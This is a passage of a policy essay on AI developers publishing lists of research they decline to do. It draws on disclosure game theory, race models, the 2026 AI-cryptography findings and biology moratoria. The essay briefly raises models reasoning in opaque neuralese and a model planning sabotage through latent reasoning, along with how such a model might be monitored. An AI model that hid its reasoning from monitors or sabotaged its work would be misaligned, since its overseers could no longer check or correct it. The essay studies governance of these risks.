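The argument also applies to research. Imagine four developers that spend 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of their research budgets on a hazardous direction, and an auditor who will certify each true figure for free. If all four stay silent, the public assumes each spends the average, 15%. The company at 0% therefore gains by disclosing its figure. The average for the remaining three is then 20%, so the company at 10% gains by disclosing too. That raises the average for the last two to 25%, so the company at 20% also discloses. Only the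 company at 30% stays silent, and the public can infer that it does so because it spends the most.

This chain of events needs conditions that AI developers don't yet meet. The proof has to be easy to produce and trustworthy, and the public has to know that each company could supply it. Companies must also have no innocent reason to refuse, but in practice developers keep quiet to protect trade secrets. Suppose half of all companies abstain from the research and 90% of them stay silent, as do all the companies that pursue it. A silent company then has a 47% chance of being an abstainer, barely below the 50% for all companies. If only half of the abstainers stayed silent, that chance would be 33%. The public can therefore infer gradually more from silence as more abstainers find it easy to speak.

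Asking every company the same precise question speeds this up. Planned Obsolescence reports that METR asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether their models used architectures that allow them to think in neuralese, and that all four said no. If one had declined to answer, its refusal would have been much more noticeable than a missing entry on a list nobody expects. But the answers were unproven statements about the models the companies had, and didn't cover what their researchers might try next.

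### What governments and employees can do with a list

A negative research agenda could show governments which dangers insiders take seriously enough to give up research over. The Transformer article *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that officials and biosecurity experts need to know immediately when a developer learns that its model can explain new routes to biological weapons. A published abstention could give them earlier notice, because a company can publish it before anyone has built the dangerous system. If several companies independently declined the same research direction, regulators would have a good candidate for a rule that covers every developer.

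Officials may doubt a developer's motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics see such warnings as business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". Readers were harsher after the announcements of 30 November 2026. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese technology report, quotes one who accused Anthropic of exploiting panic to obtain a federal charter and OpenAI of begging for a freeze before its money ran out. Such comments are evidence of distrust, but they don't establish what the companies intend. Still, a company could decline research in which it was already losing and then urge the government to ban it for everyone.

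Rivals may have the same suspicion. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two laboratories that each have private evidence of danger and must decide whether to disclose it and whether to pay for a costly safety project. Each may suspect the other of exaggerating to slow it down. In one result, both fear losing their place in the race and demand so much evidence before acting that even a compelling warning does not get them to coordinate. An abstention should be more persuasive than a warning because the company gives something up, but only if it could have done the research and would have gained from it. If an entry covers neither point, officials cannot tell whether the company met these conditions.

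Employees gain a text they can quote. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its contracts with military organisations, arguing that such work violated Google's AI principles. Because the principles were published, the signatories could accuse the company of breaking its word, which is a stronger complaint than disagreeing with its ethics. But the principles gave them no power. In August TIME reported that Google had made no meaningful response, and six months later the company deleted the relevant list from its principles.

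Staff can use the published wording to recognise research their employer has ruled out, as well as to protest against it. A researcher who joins a new project is among the few people able to see that it breaks the commitment, but only if they know what the commitment covers. An internal memo could tell them this too, but they could not cite it in public without leaking it.

### What a deletion reveals

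Once a promise is public, outsiders can compare it with what the company later does. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public models. According to Transformer, Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety test results, while OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Because Google's promise had a definite wording, critics could point to it, and defenders could reply that it did not require the report to appear at the same time as the model.

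It is harder for critics to check that a company has abstained from research than that it has published something. Anyone can see that a system card is missing, but a company can run a secret project without changing its website. A developer that changes its policy openly will delete the entry and face questions, while one that means to cheat has every reason to leave it up. A deletion is therefore good evidence that something has changed, but an entry that stays up for years is only weak evidence that the company has kept to it.

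### Pressure to match

Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on competitors copying good practice. He says job candidates encourage this by telling rival employers why they chose Anthropic, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. One episode fits his account well. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, with desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a day later that OpenAI would do the same.

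But admitting evaluators is a check, and a company gives up far less by doing so than by abandoning a line of research. Anthropic's 14-day wait was a closer test, and OpenAI's first response was not to match it. OpenAI instead proposed industry-wide limits on intelligence, which would require safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). It is also hard to tell which company is leading the other. InfoQ notes that OpenAI published a safety framework covering the whole life of a frontier model on 18 November, twelve days before Amodei's essay, and that a footnote in the essay credits OpenAI with assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer.

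The recruitment signal may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz worries that because Anthropic hires for cultural fit, candidates will praise whatever practice they think it wants to hear about, and that rivals will then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Abstentions are also easy to copy on paper. A rival can add an entry to its own list and change nothing in its laboratories, whereas if it promised evaluators badges and didn't issue them, the evaluators would soon notice. Pressure to match is therefore likely to make companies promise abstention faster than they practise it, unless it also pushes them to adopt a means of checking.

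Companies that respond to one another's promises also run a legal risk. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

### Can information make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains a result that seems to count against openness. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its precautions, so a winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The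 teams' enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

In the model, the risk of disaster for two teams with enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The danger comes from close races, because a leader that knows its lead is small reduces its precautions to stay in front.

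This result does not hold in every case. With enmity and maximum capability both at 0.5, the risk is 67% under full information and 78% under private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let luck affect who wins, instead of assuming that the highest score always does. In their version, full information is riskier than private information only when small leads are decisive. In the case they plot, it becomes riskier once a performance lead of 0.1 gives a team about a 65% chance of winning. Below that, full information is safer, because teams that learn they are far ahead or far behind have less reason to compete, and this outweighs the danger of teams learning that the race is close.

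The information in both papers is about capabilities. When a developer discloses an abstention, rivals learn about a choice, which is closer to a level of precautions. Teams in the two models cannot announce their precautions in advance, so the result applies directly only if a developer accidentally reveals capability in an entry, for example by explaining that a prototype worked alarmingly well.

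A small extension of the 2013 model shows how an announcement could change the risk. There are still two teams, enmity of 1 and public capabilities, but the leader makes a binding promise to take full precautions. If its lead is 0.2, the rival can win with precautions just under 0.8, for a risk of about 20%. Without the promise, the leader would have won with precautions of 0.2, for a risk of 80%. The promise makes everyone much safer, though the leader loses the race. If the lead is 0.8, the promise increases the risk. The leader would have won with a 20% risk, but after its promise the rival can win with hardly any precautions, for a risk of about 80%.

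The second case requires a rival hostile enough to prefer a large chance of disaster to losing. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival that far behind would let the leader win safely. The race model therefore gives a company with a comfortable lead a reason to avoid unconditional promises that a reckless competitor can exploit, but it doesn't give a general reason against publishing abstentions.

### Publishing everything else instead

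A competing proposal would make nearly all of companies' research public, which would make negative lists largely unnecessary. The AI Futures Project includes this "total research transparency" in its plan for a deal between the United States and China. Anyone could see almost anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

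This would deal with two problems that a list leaves open. If everyone could see what Juniper was doing, Larkspur would not have to rely on Juniper's word. And if Juniper did pursue latent reasoning alone, it would have to share the method at once, which would shrink its reward. In the game, that could lower the lone pursuer's payoff from 5 back to 3, where trust is useful again.

Outsiders with full access would also not need to know in advance what to look for. The METR staff member who describes the plan in Planned Obsolescence helped produce a report on the risks at four companies, and had to justify each question by its connection to misalignment, the danger of models pursuing goals that nobody intended. That ruled out requests as open as "describe your training process in detail". A friend compared the exercise to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners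 whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Full access would let outsiders object when a company broke the spirit of a vague rule, without anyone having to define every borderline case beforehand.

The same writer favours the idea but concedes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The writer expects the world to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. A negative research agenda would expose far fewer secrets.

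A published list of what a company has decided not to study would be useful even to someone with complete access to its research. Records of experiments show what researchers have tried so far, but not whether the company has ruled out a direction or hasn't reached it yet. A rival needs to know which when deciding whether to start its own programme.

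## Could the list itself do harm?

The main objection to publishing abstentions is that a reckless rival might treat a list like Larkspur's as a set of recommendations, since a capable company has examined each research direction and judged it powerful enough to be dangerous. A more careful rival might stay away from everything on the list.

### When a warning becomes a pointer

In 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda's leaders had used. It held an April 1999 memo about chemical and biological weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The group then set up a small anthrax project in Afghanistan, though no evidence has emerged that it produced a usable weapon.

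The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) provides terms for such cases. A data hazard comes from detailed information, such as the genome of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something people could already have known. Zawahiri's memo describes an attention hazard, since biological weapons were no secret. Bostrom explains that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the best, so a defender who names its worst fears does part of that search for the adversary.

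A negative research agenda should contain few data hazards, because a company that hasn't done the research has no results to leak. It may contain an idea hazard if a direction is new, and it will almost always draw some attention.

The effect of that attention depends on how hard the search is. If only one of 1,000 obscure ideas works and each test costs $10,000, someone who tries them in random order will spend about $5 million on average. If a published entry narrows the field to ten ideas, the average falls to about $55,000, which a small group could afford. So the objection is strong when an idea is obscure and cheap to try. If each test is a $100 million training run, even ten ideas cost about $550 million on average, and only a few companies could use the hint. But those few are the rivals whose conduct the list is meant to improve, so high costs protect better against terrorists than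 against competitors.

The objection is weak when the idea is already in the literature. Researchers have published papers on latent reasoning since at least 2024, and every frontier developer employs people who have read them, so Larkspur would reveal almost nothing by listing latent reasoning. The stated reason for an entry can be more hazardous than the research direction itself if it reveals how well a prototype worked.

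Saying nothing can also give an idea away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely over the internet. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. Governments and companies are gradually replacing today's systems with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

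AI models have become good at finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography, and Anthropic at first published what they found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes one attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum method for signing messages, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published four more papers, on a theoretical quantum attack.

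Other findings did affect systems in use, and the companies handled them differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies said these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

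They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected systems. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

By then the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government communications, had reportedly tried to slow the research itself. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites a New York Times report that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such work and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also names Google. Its anonymous sources say that Anthropic's work had been on hold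 since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

The NSA may go further. The proposals it has shared with companies include security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work and a first look for the agency at any significant finding. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions, but the joint statement announced no pause.

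Anthropic and OpenAI withheld work from publication, but they still did the research. Their researchers found the weaknesses they were looking for and still have the methods. The reported pause, made at a government's request, would stop further work, but it came after the companies had begun reporting their progress, and neither company has published the terms of the pause.

OpenAI had something like an internal negative research agenda. In mid-November its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Chen named integer factorisation, discrete logarithms and lattice problems in the leaked instruction, which int08h's blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes from The Information. Nearly all public-key cryptography depends on one of the three, so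 the leak gave code-breakers no new ideas, but they did learn from it that OpenAI thought its models might succeed.

### From a vague warning to a specific guess

The NSA's public notice of 2 December did not identify the weakness either. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes it as mentioning only discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". But the notice also advised organisations that could not yet switch to post-quantum cryptography to use the strongest options on a list the agency had drawn up in 2015, and outsiders found a clue in that advice. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, pointed out that the agency had dropped P-256, a very common elliptic-curve system, from its approved methods that year, and inferred that P-256 and systems of the same size were at risk.

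Other cryptographers made the same guess, which the companies have not confirmed. Wang also suspects that the NSA had known of the flaw for years, but this is speculation, and there is some evidence against it. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new.

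Even a correct guess might be of little use without the method. Users have counted on P-256 for 128 bits of security, which means an attacker would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to break it. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, stresses the difference between a result worth publishing and one that breaks real traffic. An attack that took 2<sup>118</sup> steps, about a thousandth of the expected number, would astonish the field, but nobody could carry it out. One that took 2<sup>70</sup> steps would be an emergency. Outsiders don't know where the new weakness falls on this scale, but they know that a search with AI succeeded, which is a good reason to try their own.

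Experts disagree about whether secrecy still helps. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that disclosure improves security and vagueness does not. He also argues that other researchers will probably soon reproduce the findings with unrestricted AI, if they haven't already. Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who worked at Apple and Cloudflare, agrees that others may reproduce them but thinks temporary secrecy gives defenders useful time.

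Security researchers usually compromise. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Publication informs everyone affected and teaches other designers what to avoid. But replacing the internet's encryption takes years, and a mathematical discovery may not stay secret that long. Sullivan's argument is stronger for the first few months, while large organisations replace their most important systems, but Schneier's will grow stronger as more people acquire capable models. The companies have set no date for publishing.

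### What a company gives up by abstaining

The second objection to a negative research agenda is that a company that abstains loses the benefits of the research, including knowledge that could protect people. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, makes this case for her field in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her argument is standard in the field. As Hall and colleagues put it, the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular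 attack someone found, so concealing the attack leaves the flaw in place for others to find.

The findings also led Anthropic and OpenAI to plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years from now, and led Google and Mozilla to speed up their plans. If the companies had never looked, they would also have known less about which of their unreleased models could help customers break codes.

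The benefits could outweigh the risks, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose hostile code-breakers have a 20% chance of finding a flaw in any year, and replacing the weak system would take six years without a warning. They then have a 74% chance of finding the flaw in time to use it. If a company finds it first and its warning shortens the replacement to two years, their chance falls to 36%. Abstaining would be equally safe only if the company's research raised the code-breakers' annual chance from 20% to about 49%, through leaks, theft or encouragement.

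A pause in one country can also let developers elsewhere catch up. One of the sources in Geo News said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do whatever research Americans cannot, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

This argument assumes that the flaw existed before anyone looked for it, so it is much weaker for research that would create the danger. A mirror bacterium, the synthetic organism biologists warned about in 2024, threatens nobody until someone makes one. The same is true of a model that plans sabotage through latent reasoning. Larkspur would still lose some defensive knowledge by abstaining, since a small prototype might teach it how to monitor such a model, but nobody would need that knowledge if every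 developer abstained.

Larkspur could keep some of the benefits by exempting defensive work, much as the NSA reportedly wanted a small team to carry on. But researchers who look for a weakness to repair it end up with an attack, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal this kind of work. The company would again be relying on non-publication for whatever the exempt team found.

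### Ways to reveal less

The simplest precaution is broad wording. "We will not use AI to search for attacks on widely used encryption" gives an adversary almost nothing, whereas naming a particular curve and a promising technique might save them months of searching. But broad wording also covers harmless and defensive projects, and makes violations harder for employees and evaluators to recognise. It can also spread needless alarm. After the NSA's notice, Cloudflare's chief executive told people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another widely used system, was affected. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell below $52,000 that week. Faisal cites a Financial Times report that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the standard form of RSA.

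Larkspur could instead publish a general entry and put the sensitive details in a confidential annex for a regulator or an outside evaluator. The recipient could then judge whether the boundaries made sense and whether the danger was real. But the annex would gather dangerous ideas in one place, which would make it worth stealing. The public would also have to trust the recipient, which may have its own interests. The NSA, for example, could exploit a weakness in foreign communications as well as repair one at home. A panel of independent specialists might be more neutral, and cryptographers have just formed one, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, to examine results found by AI. Such a panel would have less power than a regulator to make a company answer questions, though.

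Larkspur could also delay release, keeping an entry private for two years or until somebody else published the idea. Delay suits a flaw that defenders are repairing, because the information becomes less dangerous as they finish. It suits many abstentions less well, since nobody is repairing anything and the idea may be just as dangerous in two years. Rivals also can't respond to a decision they haven't heard about, and one may start the research during the delay.

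### Sealing an entry with a fingerprint

A cryptographic commitment lets Larkspur fix the text of an entry now and reveal it later. The method uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Under SHA-256, a standard hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the fingerprint of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint from the text, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its fingerprint.

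1. Larkspur writes the full entry and adds a long random number at the end.
2. It calculates the fingerprint of the text and number together, which is 64 characters long.
3. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere that fixes the date, such as a printed newspaper, and keeps the text and the number secret.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it releases both.
5. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one in the newspaper.

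The random number prevents guessing. Without it, Juniper could write out thousands of likely entries, calculate their fingerprints and see whether one matched.

A match shows that the exact text existed by the day the newspaper appeared. To cheat, Larkspur would have needed to prepare two different texts with the same fingerprint, which takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need more than ten trillion years. Schneier considers hash functions less vulnerable to mathematical attack than public-key systems, so the December findings give little reason to doubt this part of the method. An electronic date stamp might be less secure than the newspaper, because many such stamps rely on public-key signatures.

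The fingerprint does not prove that Larkspur kept its promise. Larkspur could seal a promise not to train a latent-reasoning model, start training one the next day and open the seal two years later. The fingerprints would still match, because they depend only on the words of the promise. Larkspur could also seal several contradictory entries and open only the most flattering one. To rule that out, it would have to number every sealed entry publicly and commit to opening them all by a certain date.

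A sealed entry also can't persuade Juniper to hold back, since Juniper can't read it. Sealing is most useful alongside a confidential annex. If Larkspur gives the text and the random number to both a regulator and an evaluator, each can check them against the public fingerprint to confirm that the other received the same wording and that Larkspur hasn't quietly weakened it since. They still have to examine Larkspur's research to find out whether it is keeping its promise.

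## What happened when biologists announced experiments they would not do?

Biologists have publicly named experiments they would not do in at least three fields: gene splicing in 1974, bird flu in 2012, and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) in 2024. The first two announcements were moratoria, in which many researchers abstain for a limited time or until stated conditions are met. The third has no end date. An AI developer that publishes what it declines to research hopes to change what others do, so the main question about each case is whether the announcement changed scientists' behaviour or only recorded a choice they had already made.

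### Gene splicing, 1974

In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, suggested a project to a graduate student, Janet Mertz. She would join DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into bacteria. Biologists call such combinations recombinant DNA. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, one of her instructors feared that the bacteria might spread harmful genes and telephoned Berg to talk him out of the experiment. Berg dropped it, as Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a US bioethics commission in 1997.

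Berg's private decision did not stop other researchers. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to splice genes into bacteria using plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Other laboratories soon asked for the plasmids. Some were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier, according to Time's *Doomsday*, which quotes Berg as "really shocked".

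Berg then chaired a committee for the US National Academy of Sciences, and in July 1974 it published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The eleven signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who had more to gain from the method than almost anyone. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

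- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

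The signatories worried because biologists did most of this work in *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other species. They asked researchers only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

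The signatories wanted the abstention to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. To make that possible, they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that it was "universally observed". Both had helped to organise it, so their word alone is not conclusive, but Cook-Deegan also knew of no violation. However, nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim can cover only scientists whose colleagues could follow their work. It cannot cover the secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union was then building, which later used genetic engineering.

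The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The organisers invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen were reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The participants concluded that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks in rooms kept below normal air pressure, and showered before leaving. Researchers doing riskier work also had to use bacteria and plasmids too weak to multiply well outside the laboratory.

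This changed the status of both types of experiment in the letter. For instance, researchers could now splice animal viruses into bacteria at the third level if they used weakened strains. But the participants kept a shorter list of experiments to defer: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning DNA containing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria whose recombinant DNA could make harmful products. On the day the meeting ended, an NIH committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

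The letter changed what other laboratories did. Their requests for plasmids show that they meant to do the experiments Berg had given up, and they appear to have waited about seven months, until the Asilomar conference. For Berg, the letter partly recorded a choice he had already made.

The fears behind the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments proved largely unfounded. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 scientists had done millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health, and NIH had relaxed its rules until most of the work was unregulated. The seven-month delay did very little harm, but a permanent ban based on the same evidence would have been a serious mistake, since the method now underlies much of modern biology and medicine.

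### The insulin race

The best-documented breach was of the guidelines that replaced the moratorium. They allowed researchers to use only plasmids that the director of NIH had certified. In early 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was racing a team at Harvard and at least one other to clone the gene for insulin. In January the NIH committee provisionally approved pBR322, an unusually good plasmid designed at UCSF, but wanted more safety data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned the news to a colleague, who phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher six months into his first job in the United States. Ullrich mistook the provisional approval for permission to use the plasmid and began work.

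At a meeting on 4 February Ullrich and others learned that the plasmid, pBR322, was not certified. They made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had. On 1 March an NIH official confirmed to Howard Goodman, one of the two laboratory directors, that nobody could use pBR322 yet. William Rutter, the other director, then telephoned NIH's deputy director. Rutter later testified that he meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the cloning with a plasmid that NIH certified in April. In May the directors announced their success to the press without mentioning the breach.

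The chairman of UCSF's safety committee heard a rumour from a laboratory technician, but the committee never learned enough to recognise a violation. William Gartland, who ran the NIH office responsible for the guidelines, apparently learned of the violation in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned to ask about it. Wade's article led to a Senate hearing, and investigations by UCSF and NIH ended in "no further action".

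A federal judge took a harsher view in a patent case in 1995. The decision, which Cook-Deegan reprints, found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February and that their published insulin data came from the forbidden plasmid. Goodman had contacted the drug company Eli Lilly and the new biotechnology firm Genentech within two weeks of learning that the cloning had worked. In his notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March, he wrote, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." In 1997 an appeals court reversed the judge's ruling that this conduct made the patent unenforceable. But nobody in the case disputed that the breach had happened or that it began as a misunderstanding.

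The plasmid was harmless. NIH certified it that July, and Cook-Deegan notes that it was safer than the one Ullrich used to repeat the work. The episode is more useful as evidence about incentives. The NIH committee met every three months, while the laboratories were competing day to day. Congress was considering strict laws on recombinant DNA that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of a violation might have helped them pass. The threat of legislation gave scientists a good reason to obey the guidelines, but also a reason to keep quiet about any violation.

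The other known violation was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, after saying he would not. Researchers traded rumours for months before the *Los Angeles Times* published the story. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Like the insulin breach, the case became public through gossip and a journalist rather than official review. A records request by an environmental group exposed a third apparent breach, at Harvard, which turned out to be a paperwork mix-up.

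### Bird flu, 2012

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that has killed about half the people known to have caught it but seldom passes from one person to another. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo created altered viruses that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether such a virus could arise naturally. In December, the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the main conclusions, without details that would help someone repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

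On 20 January 2012, thirty-nine flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in a letter, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012). They would not do research with highly pathogenic H5N1 that led to "viruses that are more transmissible in mammals", or experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They would continue to study strains that emerged in nature.

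The signatories wanted to give governments time to decide how to handle the research, and said that scientists needed to explain its benefits and their safety measures more clearly, as Lab Manager reports in *Scientists voluntarily pause controversial research*. They never suggested that the research was wrong. The pause was not entirely their own idea, since Paul Keim, who chaired the US government's biosecurity advisory board, had promoted it along with Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

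By then the two teams had finished the most controversial experiments and sent the results to the journals, so the researchers were abstaining only from the next experiments. The journals published both papers in full later that year, after the advisory board changed its mind.

The 60 days ended without an international agreement on safety rules, and the researchers extended the pause indefinitely. In October, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) argued that experts had now analysed the risks carefully. But governments still disagreed about how secure the laboratories had to be. Dutch advisers considered Fouchier's existing laboratory secure enough, at an enhanced version of the second-highest biosafety level, while Canada's public health agency required the highest.

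The pause ended in January 2013 with another letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. The researchers argued that the benefits of the work outweighed the risks because a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge naturally. They told colleagues not to restart the work in countries that had not yet set conditions for it, including the United States. No one seems to have reported a breach, but the evidence of compliance is again the absence of complaints from colleagues in a small field.

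This announcement changed behaviour less than the 1974 letter had. It probably delayed some experiments by a year, since the people who could do them signed it, but they always intended to resume and gave up nothing permanently. The pause was also less well designed. Berg's committee had tied its moratorium to evaluating the hazards and asked for a meeting to do that. The flu researchers set an end date, and when it arrived they had no agreed test for deciding whether to continue.

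In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for research expected to make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. This is a kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a special review of such proposals, and in 2019 it let work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier go ahead.

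A broader policy, written under President Biden in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it did, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a replacement. They missed the 120-day deadline he set. The order also required them to plan for research that receives no federal money, which the earlier funding pause could not control.

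### Mirror life, 2024

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody can make one yet, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

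In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of those molecules, might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

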